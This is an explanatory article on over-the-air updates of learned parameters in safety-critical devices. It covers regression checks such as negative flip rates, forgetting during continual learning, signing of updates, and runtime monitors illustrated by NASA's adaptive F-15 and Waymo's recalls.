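# Over-the-air updates of learned functions in deployed systems: checking for regressions and controlling who can load new parameters

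## Learned functions, their parameters and the path of an update

An over-the-air (OTA) update is a change to software or data that a maker sends to a deployed device over a network. Cars receive such updates, and medical devices, aircraft and weapons can too. Makers increasingly use them to replace part of a learned function, which is a function whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data instead of rules written by a programmer. One example is a function that detects pedestrians in camera images. The numbers are called parameters (in a neural network, the weights and biases), and fitting them is called training. During training, a computer runs the function on many examples with known answers, measures the error, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats these steps many times.

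When a device in service receives new parameters, engineers need to know whether the new version is at least as safe as the old one everywhere that matters, and whether the parameters came from someone entitled to load them. They answer the first question with tests, proofs and reviews, and the second with cryptography and rules about who holds which keys. Both answers depend on exactly what changes inside the device when a new file arrives.

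### Code and parameters

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the usual layout of an autonomous machine as sensors, then decision and control logic, then actuators such as brakes. In a car, a learned function is in the middle stage and runs on an electronic control unit (ECU), one of the vehicle's embedded computers.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a small but complete example, a pedestrian emergency braking system called SMIRK that was built and tested in a driving simulator. A radar unit tracks objects ahead of the car, and ordinary code calculates the time to collision. If that time is under four seconds, the code passes the latest camera image to the pedestrian detector, a neural network. When the detector finds a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training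 data, and hand-written rules reject implausible detections, such as flying pedestrians. If the combined confidence is above a threshold, the brake module applies the brakes. Two of the seven parts are trained models, and the other five are hand-written code.

The detector has about 7.5 million parameters, which take up about 30 megabytes at four bytes each. It must process at least ten images a second. At that minimum rate and SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, the car travels almost two metres between images, so a more accurate network that takes three times as long may be no improvement. More generally, *AdaptAV* (2026) points out that the perception models in vehicles may not be the most precise ones available, because computing power and memory are limited.

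The code that runs the network reads the parameters from memory and performs the same multiplications and additions whatever their values, so a maker can store the parameters apart from the code. Edge Impulse, whose tools put machine learning on small devices, advises developers who want OTA model updates to move the model out of the application and into its own file or memory partition. The OpenSwarm project has built such an arrangement for a microcontroller, which loads weights and biases into a ready-made engine and can receive new networks remotely. MathWorks' *Update Network Parameters at Run Time* gives a short example of a program that overwrites a network's parameters and keeps running without anyone regenerating the code. MathWorks supports this only for certain kinds of layer, and only in generated code that does not depend on third-party libraries. If a maker chooses instead to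 compile the model into the program, the device needs new software to get a new model.

A toy detector shows how much a new file can do. Let x₁ measure how upright a shape is and x₂ how much it moves, each from 0 to 1. The fixed code computes

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

and reports a pedestrian whenever s is above zero. The old file contains w₁ = 2, w₂ = 1 and b = −1.5. The new file swaps the two weights and keeps b. For a crouching person who is moving (x₁ = 0.3, x₂ = 0.8), the old file gives −0.1 and the new one 0.4, so the update finds somebody whom the detector used to miss. For a person standing almost still (x₁ = 0.9, x₂ = 0.1), the old file gives 0.4 and the new one −0.4, and the update loses somebody whom the detector used to find. Not a character of the code has changed.

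The difference between the two scores is x₂ − x₁, so the score changes unless the two inputs are equal. The verdict changes only where the score crosses zero. Real networks are far more complicated, but all their inputs also pass through the same parameters, so a change made to improve results on one kind of image can alter the output on any other. Engineers call an input that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong a negative flip.

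Aviation already has a category for parameter files. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, defines a "parameter data item" as data that influences the software's behaviour "without modifying the executable object code", as quoted on the consultancy AFuzion's page *PDI’s*. *DO-178C-based parameter data item airworthiness certification strategy* (Zhong, Tan and colleagues, 2025) recommends approving such data together with the software when it is embedded there, and separately when it stands alone.

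The checks that go with the category fit learned parameters badly. According to a topic paper on the standard's two objectives for parameter files (Forum for Aeronautical Software, 2022), the applicant must show that each element of the file has "the correct value". This makes sense for a fuel tank's capacity, but no requirement fixes the correct value of an individual weight in a pedestrian detector because, as the National Academies put it, the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples. Correctness for a learned function is a property of the whole file's behaviour. For software at the more critical levels, the applicant must also show that verification has covered every element. In a typical image network, nearly every parameter takes part in processing every image, so one test image could come close to satisfying that rule while providing very little evidence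 of correctness.

It also depends on the rest of the device. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, replaced the perception network in a simulated driving system but kept the control part, which had learned to drive from the original network's output. The replacement had the same design and training data, and differed only in the random numbers from which training started. Judged by itself, it was about as good as the original, scoring 0.586 against 0.593 for labelling the scene around the car. Yet the driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations, fell from 98.6 to 34.9.

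The result comes from a single scenario, a right turn and a merge into dense traffic, and from a design that is unusually prone to this failure because its perception network outputs a compact string of numbers whose meaning is specific to that network. SMIRK's detector outputs something with an agreed meaning, a pedestrian at a certain place in the image. But SMIRK's code also compares a confidence value with a threshold. If a new detector gives systematically higher or lower confidence values than the old one, the car will brake more or less often, even if the new detector ranks images just as well.

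### Why makers replace parameters

One reason to update a working detector despite these risks is that things keep appearing that were not in its training data. The National Academies call such an environment an open world and conclude that systems working there need an "outer loop" of detecting novelties, collecting data on them and retraining. They stress that novelties appear even within the operating domain, the set of conditions in which a function is approved to work. Familiar things that were rare in the training data can also cause errors when they become more common, because training tends to achieve a low average error while leaving larger errors on rare cases.

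SMIRK's requirements, for instance, cover only upright pedestrians. In a test reported in *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a vehicle encountered a person lying down. The researchers recorded the scene and retrained the perception model on it, and the model recognised the person on the second encounter. The test shows that this loop can work, but not what else the retraining changed, which is harder to establish. *Adaptive Neural Networks for Intelligent Data-Driven Development* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) makes it a design goal to add new classes of object "while preserving existing performance".

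Hardware changes as well. A later model year may have more cameras, or the same cameras in other positions, so the network receives images unlike those it was trained on. Retraining only the perception network for the new sensors is not enough. When Li and colleagues did this for a changed number and placement of cameras, again leaving the control part unchanged, the driving score dropped to 15.3. Retraining the control part as well brought the score back to 97.6 and took 22 hours of computation.

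The most pressing reason for an update is a fault found in service. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, described one to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the country's vehicle safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On April 11 and 19, 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On May 18, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. Waymo restricted freeway driving and decided on a recall on June 8. It began updating the cars on June 16 and had updated all 3,871 affected vehicles capable of driverless operation by June 29, without taking them to a workshop.

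Waymo described the remedy only as software that recognizes construction zones better and ranks hazards differently, so it is not clear how much of it consisted of new parameters. The distinction between new parameters and other software changes matters when choosing a fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers another Waymo recall, of cars that might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane. Better detection would not have helped there, because the failure came after detection.

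### From version A to version B

Suppose a carmaker has 100,000 cars on the road, all with the same camera, radar, ECU and code, and all running version A of a pedestrian detector that can trigger the brakes. Reports from the road show that version A misses some pedestrians in poor light. The maker has trained version B, which does better on them, and wants to replace A with B in every car. Only the parameter file differs. Both versions are frozen, meaning that their parameters stay as they are until another file arrives. (With in-field learning, by contrast, each car would adjust its own parameters while driving.)

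An update starts with field data. A car cannot transmit everything its camera records, so makers commonly set triggers, such as hard braking or a disagreement between two sensors, and upload the seconds around each event. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes this event-triggered collection in the vehicle, with the heavy computation done in the cloud. In *AdaptAV*, the car instead sends compressed video continuously, and a larger model in the cloud guides the retraining of the small one in the car. In either case, a person or a program has to mark where the pedestrians are, and marking errors pass into the parameters.

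Retraining then produces candidates, and the maker keeps one, version B. The survey recommends recording the exact data, settings and saved training state that produced each candidate, because otherwise nobody can later reconstruct why it behaves as it does. The maker must also keep some data out of training. Borg and colleagues split their data strictly into three sets. The developers trained the detector on three simulated figures, including a man in casual clothes, and tested it on the child and the construction worker only in the final verification.

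The maker then compares B with A, ideally on the same recordings, so that a gain on one kind of image does not mask a loss on another. The next step is requalification, which means renewing the evidence that the changed system is fit for service. B has to run inside the whole device, with the real timing, memory and brake logic. Even a modest function can require a lot of evidence. The safety case for SMIRK's detector, the structured argument that it is acceptably safe for its stated use, rests on 34 separate items, one of which is the trained model.

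If the evidence is good enough, someone authorized to release software signs the file. A digital signature is data made with a secret key that lets each car check who approved the file and that nobody has altered it since. The maker then sends the file out, usually to a small part of the fleet first.

The fixed code in the car then checks the signature, and it should also check that the file is complete and intended for this particular ECU. According to slides by Intecs Solutions (2021), UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) on vehicle software updates also requires the car to start an update only with enough power, carry it out safely, restore the function if the update fails, and inform the user. Hogan Lovells' *New cyber security and software update rules in the automotive industry* notes that the regulation's definition of a software update includes "a change of the configuration parameters".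 That wording appears broad enough to cover a file of learned weights. Once the checks have passed, the car activates version B, preferably while parked and with version A still in memory so that the maker can revert to it.

The last step of an update is monitoring, which requires a record of which car ran which version on which day. A dispute over how Waymo's cars behave around school buses shows why. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo updated all affected vehicles between November 5 and 17, 2025, to keep them stationary for buses with flashing red lights. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that a Texas school district counted five more incidents in November, after Waymo had spoken of a fix. But the 12 citations in the recall report all date from November 14 or earlier, when the update was still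 spreading through the fleet. Without knowing which version each car was running, one cannot tell whether the update failed or had not yet been installed.

The comparison and the requalification test whether the new version is no worse than the old one, and monitoring later corrects the result if it was wrong. The signing and the check on the device establish only that the update is authorised. The signature check would pass version B even if B missed every child in the road, provided that the maker had signed it. Waymo's freeway problem is a milder, real case. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that after at least eight further incidents in October and early November 2026, the company sent out another update on November 6, and within days three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones. Waymo then recalled all 4,488 driverless vehicles, according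 to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Nothing suggests that the update made the cars worse, but it did not fix the fault, even though it came from the right sender.

The cars should reject a stranger's detector even if it beats both A and B on every recording the maker owns, because nobody responsible for the fleet has approved it and good results on known recordings do not rule out hidden behaviour on others. Test results also apply only to the file that was tested. If somebody swaps version B for another file between the laboratory and the road, the evidence about B no longer applies to what the cars are running.

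## Learning in the field or replacing one frozen version with another

The evidence a maker needs depends on how often the parameters change and who changes them. There are four basic arrangements.

In the simplest arrangement, the maker sets the parameters before sale and never replaces them. This suits a device that has no network connection or whose surroundings hardly change. The carmaker with 100,000 cars instead replaces one frozen version with another. Between releases, all the cars compute the same function.

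In the remaining arrangements, the device learns in the field. In learning within fixed bounds, the device can adjust some of its parameters, but the designers limit how far the parameters can move or how much the result can affect the device's behaviour. A simple example is a pressure sensor that corrects its own calibration within a set range. In unrestricted learning, the device may change any parameter by any amount in response to whatever it encounters.

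Federated learning can fall on either side of this divide. A server sends every device the same parameters, each device trains a copy on its own data, and the devices send back only the changes. The server then combines them, usually as a weighted average:

w_new = w_old + (n₁Δ₁ + n₂Δ₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …)

Here Δ₁ is the change from the first device and n₁ is the number of examples it trained on. The recordings never leave the cars. Safety depends on which parameters control the brakes. If each car drives with the frozen version while training a copy on the side, and the maker tests the combined version before releasing it, this is ordinary replacement with the training spread across the fleet. If a car brakes using its own locally trained copy, this is in-field learning. Even in the first case, the maker cannot inspect the recordings behind the changes and needs test data from elsewhere.

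### The argument for freezing

The argument against in-field learning is that safety evidence applies only to the fixed function that was tested. Learning changes that function and the device cannot repeat the tests, so the evidence no longer applies once the device starts to learn. The changed function may still be safe, but nobody has shown that it is.

Learning changes the function, and the toy detector showed that a change that helps in one situation can cause harm in another. Training reduces the error on the examples it uses, but nothing in the procedure protects skills that those examples do not require. Researchers call the loss of old skills through new training catastrophic forgetting.

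In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured how successive updates affect driving planners, networks that take in the positions of surrounding road users and output a path for the car. They updated a planner on seven groups of recorded traffic scenes, one group after another. They froze its six million original parameters and trained only small added modules with 0.61% as many parameters. They tested the planner before and after the updates in 56 simulated scenarios drawn from all seven groups. Before the updates, it passed 48, meaning that it caused no collision, stayed on the road in the right direction and made progress. Afterwards, it failed 28 of those 48 and passed only two of the eight it had previously failed. Its overall driving score fell from 0.823 to 0.318.

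Almost all of the damage came with the last group. The score after each of the first six updates averaged about 0.79, so there was little reason to expect the seventh to ruin the planner.

The same experiment tested a remedy called rehearsal or replay, in which training on new examples includes some stored old ones. With 512 stored examples from each completed group, the planner finished at 0.828, having lost one scenario and gained two. Rehearsal added 19% to the number of examples processed in training. It worked less well for a second, weaker planner, which fell from 0.528 to 0.454, although that drop was within the margin of error. Without rehearsal, the second planner fell to 0.378. The order of the groups also affected the results. When the first planner received them in reverse, it finished at 0.776 even without rehearsal.

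Forgetting is common but not inevitable. *H2C* (2025) reports that a network predicting the movements of road users had a 28.76% higher miss rate on its first task after learning others. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting* (2025) describes an object detector that learned to recognise fruit and lost very little of its earlier ability, even without countermeasures. In *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026), a system for spotting defective products forgot nothing on two benchmarks because the main part of its network stayed frozen. But the planner that collapsed also had a frozen main part, so freezing most of the parameters is not enough by itself to prevent forgetting.

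Another remedy discourages changes to the parameters that mattered most for old skills. Barari and Barari (2025), in *Continual Learning Models in Aviation Systems*, explain it with a monitor that has learned to diagnose faults in one type of aircraft engine and must now learn another. Training minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where L_new is the error on the new engine, θᵢ* is the old value of parameter i, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old diagnoses depended on it. A high λ protects old skills and makes new ones harder to learn. The penalty makes harmful changes expensive without ruling them out, so it gives no guarantee, unlike methods that preserve a formally proved property.

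Li, Mao and colleagues ran all their updates offline, as a maker would. Forgetting is therefore as much a risk when one frozen version replaces another as when a car learns on the road. A maker can check for it by rerunning the old scenarios before release, but if a car forgets on the road, the loss may go unnoticed until the car next encounters the forgotten situation.

### Learning the wrong things

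A device in service usually has nobody to tell it the right answers. If it uses its own outputs as labels, it can reinforce its mistakes. The toy detector from earlier had w₁ = 2, w₂ = 1 and b = −1.5, and it missed a crouching person (x₁ = 0.3, x₂ = 0.8) with a score of −0.1. Suppose it treats that result as correct and subtracts half of each input from the matching weight and 0.5 from b. The new values are w₁ = 1.85, w₂ = 0.6 and b = −2. The crouching person's score falls to −0.97, and the score for the person standing almost still falls from 0.4 to −0.28, so the detector now misses both. Real systems take much smaller steps, but over many updates the effect can add up.

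When a car learns by itself, anyone who controls what its camera sees can influence what it learns, because manipulated examples change its parameters directly. Poisoned field data also threaten a maker's retraining, but there the manipulated examples must first get past the maker's selection, labelling and tests.

In-field learning would also make the cars in a fleet diverge, because each would learn from different roads, and 100,000 cars would soon be running 100,000 versions. If every car drives 30 kilometres a day, the maker gains three million kilometres of experience daily with a version shared by the whole fleet, but only 30 with a version that exists in a single car. Engineers would learn little about the other cars from a fault found in one, and they could reproduce the fault only if they had saved that car's parameters. The maker's signature would lose much of its value, because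 nobody would have approved the parameters that the car produced after the maker signed the original ones.

### Tests on the device

Whether a device can repeat its tests depends partly on its hardware. In *What changes after deployment?*, Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues (2026) reviewed about 70 works, most from after 2023, on learning in microcontrollers, which have around a megabyte of working memory. Training has to fit into memory alongside normal operation, labelled data are scarce, and nobody can validate the adapted system before it operates in the field. Typical tasks are modest, such as learning the user's chosen wake word. The reviewers also see a persistent gap between research benchmarks and real deployments.

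Hardware is becoming less of a limit on learning in the field. Jadhav's *On-Device Continual Learning for TinyML Devices* (2021) describes a form of rehearsal that stores compressed intermediate results instead of images and needs up to 4.5 times less memory. In *Domain-Incremental Continual Learning for Robust and Efficient Keyword Spotting* (2026), a microcontroller recognises spoken keywords with 94.31% accuracy using 64 microjoules per sample. Object recognition is harder. *Hypnos* (2026) pairs a device that learns as it works with a charger that has more memory and computing power and consolidates the learning offline. The device reached 78.6% on a standard benchmark, 3.4 percentage points above the best comparable system, but it took 7.79 seconds per image, which is far too slow for SMIRK's pedestrian detector.

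A car's computer is much more powerful than these chips, so computing time may not be the main obstacle there. Missing labels will still be an obstacle, and a faster processor cannot repeat track tests or a human review of the safety case.

*Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-testing system that US Navy researchers designed to track what happens on the decks of aircraft carriers, where conditions keep changing. The system has several small image classifiers, each trained for different conditions, and another network that weights their outputs. Every classifier has a reserved set of parameters and an active set, which the device trains on new images. The active set replaces the reserved one only if it meets the safety and performance standards. In addition, either the reserved set must have failed those standards, or the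 active set must be better and the operators must have told the system to maximise performance. A human must also approve the change, unless the operators have switched that requirement off.

A runtime monitor, a program that checks the system while it operates, keeps a test set to detect forgetting. It can alert people, start retraining or shut the system down. In effect, this replaces one frozen version with another, with the device doing some of the work of the maker's laboratory.

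The experiments used small images of rotated digits. A classifier trained on rotations of up to 10 degrees got every digit right between 10 and 20 degrees, but only 22% between 90 and 120. Retraining on the device kept accuracy up well beyond the original range when the rotation changed slowly, but made no significant difference when it changed quickly.

The stored test set can catch the loss of an old skill because the maker supplied the answers, but it cannot show how well the system handles new conditions. Goodman and colleagues acknowledge that the device cannot measure its accuracy on live data, so they used measures of confidence and of similarity to the training data instead. These correlated with accuracy in the experiments, but the experiments used rotated digits, which is weak evidence that the measures would work on a ship's deck. They left testing of the component that would certify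 the system's future behaviour to later work. *A Framework for Certification of Continuous Learning Systems* (O'Shea, 2022) had already listed as an open question whether the design would scale to more complex images.

### NASA's adaptive F-15

Safety evidence can concern a limit that holds whatever the learned function computes, so it doesn't have to concern one fixed function. A monitor checks the function's output and hands control to a simple conventional controller if the output crosses the limit. The monitor and the fallback controller never change, so engineers can test them in the ordinary way.

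NASA used this approach in its Intelligent Flight Control System project, which flew neural networks that learned in flight on a heavily modified F-15 with a pilot on board. The aim was to keep a damaged aircraft controllable. The system compared the aircraft's response with that of an ideal reference model, and three small networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, learned corrections that reduced the difference. Together they had only 23 weights. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, give the learning rule, which ran 80 times a second:

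Δw = −G(e·x + L·|e|·w)Δt

In this formula e is the error, x is an input to the network and w is the weight on it. G sets the speed of learning, and L pulls the weights back towards zero so that they do not keep growing. The designers also capped each weight and added a "dead zone", a range of small errors from which the networks did not learn. They set the dead zone at 120% of the errors that a healthy aircraft produced in simulation.

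The networks ran on a single processor with no backup, so the engineers had to plan for any possible output. The worst case was a sudden command to move a control surface to its limit. Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, describe a first monitor that tracked the aircraft's motion and reacted too late. When they inserted such a command, the monitor disconnected the networks at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g.

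The engineers then added a monitor that checked the network's command instead. It kept a slowly moving window around the command. Inside the window, the command could change as fast as the hardware allowed. If the command kept moving in one direction, it reached the edge of the window, where the monitor slowed it and stopped the learning. If this lasted more than 0.1 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the conventional controller took over. With this monitor, the same fault produced only about 2.3 g.

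To check the loads on the airframe, the team simulated each manoeuvre repeatedly, inserting the fault half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. If the load exceeded 80% of the design limit, they flew the test condition only if further analysis cleared it. This evidence did not depend on what the networks had learned. Bosworth reports in *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System* that the monitors disconnected the networks in flight only after very aggressive inputs from the pilot.

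The networks were safe enough to fly, but at first they did not improve the handling. In 2006, two pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft while the software simulated a jammed tail surface, and rated the handling from 1 (best) to 10. Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, report an average of 4 without learning and 5 with it. After a redesign, the average improved to 3. They caution that a definitive rating would need more data.

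With the same simulated failures, one pilot got into a rolling oscillation and gave ratings as bad as 7, while the other had no such trouble. The networks had learned different weights on the two pilots' flights, so the learned function diverged even on a single aircraft. In the bad cases, the pitch network had acquired a weight that distorted the response to roll commands. A larger weight in the roll network would have cancelled the distortion, but the roll errors fell within the dead zone, a range of small errors in which the network stops adjusting to avoid learning too much. The design had a mathematical proof that errors and weights would stay bounded, but this didn't rule out an oscillation with small errors.

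The redesign removed an input that was almost the same as the error signal and had made some weights grow too easily. It also simplified the dead zones, slowed learning during large manoeuvres and made the weights decay over time.

Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, explained why the usual certification methods fail for adaptive flight controllers. Engineers use standard margins to measure how far a conventional controller is from instability, but these margins lose their meaning when the controller keeps changing. Stability proofs assume a model of the aircraft, which damage can make wrong, and they guarantee that errors will eventually shrink but not how fast. No procedure reliably shows that learning reaches a correct solution in time, and there may be several equally correct sets of weights, or none. Once errors are small, the controller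 learns mostly from sensor noise and can drift away from a good solution. Ten years later, Nguyen (2018), in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, reported that no adaptive flight control software had been approved for commercial airspace, and warned that incorrect learning is worse than no learning.

The approach also depends on a working fallback. The conventional controller could fly the F-15 with a simulated failure. If real damage left only the networks able to control the aircraft, disconnecting them would not make it safe.

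A pedestrian detector is even harder to bound. A monitor can recognise an excessive command to a control surface by its size and duration, but when the detector misses a child, its output is the same as for an empty road. One option is to keep frozen version A running and let the learner add detections but not remove any. Learning could then never make the car miss someone version A would have found. False detections could still cause needless braking, which is dangerous on a fast road, so the bound would have to cover that too.

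### The cost of freezing

A frozen function performs worse when the data it receives no longer resemble its training data, as happened with the Navy's digit classifier. The National Academies describe the same problem in medicine, where an imaging system trained at a university hospital makes more errors at a hospital that treats mainly veterans or people from rural areas. The system's parameters haven't changed, but the original test results no longer describe how it performs.

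Designers can recover some flexibility without learning. Aircraft commonly use gain scheduling, in which engineers prepare several sets of controller settings and the flight computer selects one according to conditions such as speed and altitude. Jacklin notes that engineers can test each set in the conditions it was chosen for. A carmaker could similarly install separate frozen detectors for day and night, and test the switching between them. This approach works only for conditions somebody has foreseen, which is why NASA turned to learning for damaged aircraft.

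Known faults also persist in every device until the next release. In Waymo's freeway recall of June 2026, more than eleven weeks passed between the first incident and the last car's update. Waymo reduced the danger in the meantime by restricting freeway driving, which shows that a maker can shrink the operating domain faster than it can change the function. Learning in the field would not necessarily have been quicker. A car that drives past a closure sign without hitting anything gets no signal that it has made a mistake, and cannot learn from it until somebody supplies the right answer.

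## What counts as a regression

Before replacing version A of the pedestrian detector with version B, the carmaker has to decide what would make B unacceptable. The simplest test is to run both versions on the same labelled images and count the errors. Suppose the maker does this with 10,000 images, some with pedestrians and some without. Version A gets 200 wrong and version B gets 150 wrong, so the error rate falls from 2% to 1.5%. An image-by-image comparison is less reassuring:

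| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 9,710 | 90 |
| A wrong | 140 | 60 |

The 140 images that A got wrong and B gets right are positive flips. The 90 images that A got right and B gets wrong are negative flips, and they make up 60% of B's errors. The average hides them because it depends only on the difference between the two kinds of flip:

errors of B − errors of A = negative flips − positive flips = 90 − 140 = −50

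The same improvement could come from 50 positive flips and no negative ones, or from 200 positive and 150 negative ones.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measure regression by the negative flip rate:

NFR = (number of inputs that the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong) / (number of all test inputs)

In the example, the negative flip rate is 90/10,000, or 0.9%. This rate cannot exceed the new version's error rate, so accurate models always have low negative flip rates. Yan and colleagues therefore also divide it by the rate expected if the two versions' errors were unrelated. Here the expected rate is 0.98 × 0.015, or 1.47%, so the relative rate is 61%. Version B makes only 39% fewer new errors than an equally accurate detector with unrelated errors would.

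Published negative flip rates are not always comparable, because their denominators can differ. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide negative flips by the number of inputs the old version got right, rather than by all inputs. This makes little difference for the pedestrian detector (90/9,800 is 0.92%), but it would double the rate for an old version that was right only half the time.

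### Stricter and looser demands

A maker could require that B be no worse in any subgroup of images, as well as better on average. Suppose 2,000 of the images show poor light, where B was meant to improve. Errors there fall from 120 to 40, with 100 positive and 20 negative flips. On the 8,000 images in good light, errors rise from 80 to 110, with 40 positive and 70 negative flips. Version B is better on average but worse in good light, where most driving probably takes place. The result depends on which groups the maker chooses, since a split by lighting would not show whether B does worse on images of wheelchair users. Smaller groups reveal more but make it harder to tell a real loss from chance.

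The maker can also keep a list of critical cases and require B to handle every one that A handled. If one of the 20 negative flips in poor light is a child stepping out from between parked cars, B fails this test even though it passes the subgroup test for poor light by a wide margin. A version may also handle everything on a short list and get worse at everything else. The maker also has to keep the listed cases out of training, or the test may show only that B has memorised them.

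Another approach weights errors by the harm they could do. Suppose all the flips in poor light concern missed pedestrians and all the flips in good light concern false alarms. If a missed pedestrian counts 10 and a false alarm 1, B removes 1,040 units of harm (100 × 10 + 40) and adds 270 (20 × 10 + 70). B passes easily, although it fails the subgroup test in good light. It would fail the weighted test only if a false alarm counted more than about 2.7 times as much as a missed pedestrian. However, this approach lets the maker offset 20 people the car no longer detects against 100 others it now does.

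An update can also cause a regression by reducing robustness, the ability to give the right answer when the input changes slightly. The toy detector had weights of 2 and 1 in the old file and 1 and 2 in the new one, with b = −1.5 in both. For a person with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5, the old score is 0.2 and the new one is 0.1, so both versions detect the person. If camera noise lowers both inputs by 0.05, the old score falls to 0.05 and the new one to −0.05, so only the new version misses the person. The update has made the detector less robust here, even though the original image shows no flip.

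In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024), Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues measured this loss in seven image classifiers. They used adversarial examples, which are images an attacker has altered very slightly to cause an error. They counted a robustness negative flip when their attack failed against the old model but succeeded against the new one. Even when the new model was more robust on average, these flips affected roughly 2% to 6% of the test images. Very few were also ordinary negative flips, so a test on unaltered images would have missed nearly all of them. But the attacks search for the worst possible small change, so rain or camera noise may cause far fewer flips.

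None of these tests covers the behaviour of the whole vehicle. In *ContinualDrive*, Li and colleagues tested two driving planners after each series of updates. They measured the average distance between the planned path and the path a human driver had taken, then let the planner drive in a simulator. For the weaker planner, the updated version planned paths closer to the human's in 6 of 12 series, but it drove worse than the original in all 12. In one series, the average distance fell from 3.56 to 3.37 metres while the driving score fell from 0.528 to 0.364. The path test takes recorded situations one at a time, so errors cannot build up as they can in the simulator, where the planner has to continue from wherever its own decisions have taken the car.

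The vehicle can also get worse because its parts no longer fit together. An updated perception network may describe the scene in a form that the unchanged control part did not learn to use. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Li and colleagues repaired such mismatches with a small extra layer that converts the new network's output into the form the control part expects. In their hardest test, with a perception network trained on real street images and then used in a simulator, the layer preserved over 91% of the original driving score. Fitting it took 0.91 hours, compared with 22.18 hours for retraining. The update had therefore left most of the driving ability intact and mainly broken the connection between the two parts.

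Each of these demands also needs a reference version. Researchers who study forgetting usually compare a model's final score on a skill with its score just after it learned that skill. In *ContinualDrive*, this measure showed no detectable change across the weaker planner's 12 series, because the planner was already worse than the original just after learning each group of scenes. For the people in and around the car, the relevant comparison is with the version the car runs now. The maker should also keep some older versions as references, because if each release is allowed to lose 0.1 percentage points in a subgroup compared with the one before, ten releases could lose a whole point without any of them failing.

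### Right by luck

The strictest rule allows no flips. Yan and colleagues point out that a maker can always meet it by releasing version A again, but then nothing improves. Researchers who want both fewer flips and better accuracy tend to relax the rule. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), Xie and colleagues first required a negative flip rate of zero, or below a fixed limit, and then replaced that requirement with an extra term in training that only discourages flips. Angioni and colleagues allow a small loss because training examples are limited and noisy, and some tolerance leaves room for larger gains in accuracy.

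A more basic objection is that A may have got some images right by luck. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 images are so blurred that each version can only guess, and each guesses right half the time. A gets about 50 right, and B gets about half of those wrong. This produces about 25 negative flips and 25 positive ones, without any loss of skill. Requiring zero flips would force B to reproduce A's guesses. Labelling errors have a similar effect. If someone has labelled a bin as a pedestrian and A makes the same mistake, B's correct answer counts as a negative flip.

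A regression can matter even when the old version was right partly by luck. Version A may have detected people at a certain crossing partly because it had learned to associate painted stripes with pedestrians. Version B, trained on more images of empty crossings, relies less on the stripes and misses a person who is barely visible. This new error is poor evidence that B is the worse detector, but it leaves the person on the crossing less safe than before.

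To help judge whether A found the person by luck, makers can train ten copies of A from different random starting points and count how many find the person. If nine do, A's success was probably not a fluke, and B has lost something that training normally provides. If five do, A was probably lucky. Makers can also check neighbouring frames of the same video, where a lucky detection is less likely to recur.

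Requiring zero negative flips makes sense for a list of critical cases in which the right answer is obvious to a person and A reliably produces it. For the rest of the test set, it makes more sense to limit the rate and inspect the individual flips. The running example has only 90, few enough for one engineer to look at in a day.

### Why retrained models flip

Training has random elements, including the starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples. Many sets of parameters have nearly the same average error but make their errors on different inputs. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of a network that differed only in their random starting values. Each was right on 78.3% of the test images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but the two differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences are negative flips, replacing one copy with the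 other gives a negative flip rate of 5.2%, although the data and design are unchanged. Even replacing AlexNet, a much older and weaker network, with one of these copies gave a rate of 3%.

Starting retraining from the old parameters keeps the new version closer to the old one. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, retrained text classifiers like those voice assistants use to work out what a user wants. When they added training data for a classifier of banking questions, starting from the old model instead of a general language model reduced the negative flip rate from 3.0% to 1.6%. For a broader set of requests, the rate fell only from 3.3% to 2.8%.

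Adding categories causes further flips. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) explains this in terms of the margin, which is the score of the correct category minus the highest score among the others. An input with a small margin flips easily. If the carmaker adds a category for people on electric scooters, the network has to fit it in among the existing ones, and the margins for some pedestrians will shrink. Inputs with large margins can also flip, for instance when the new version learns a misleading association.

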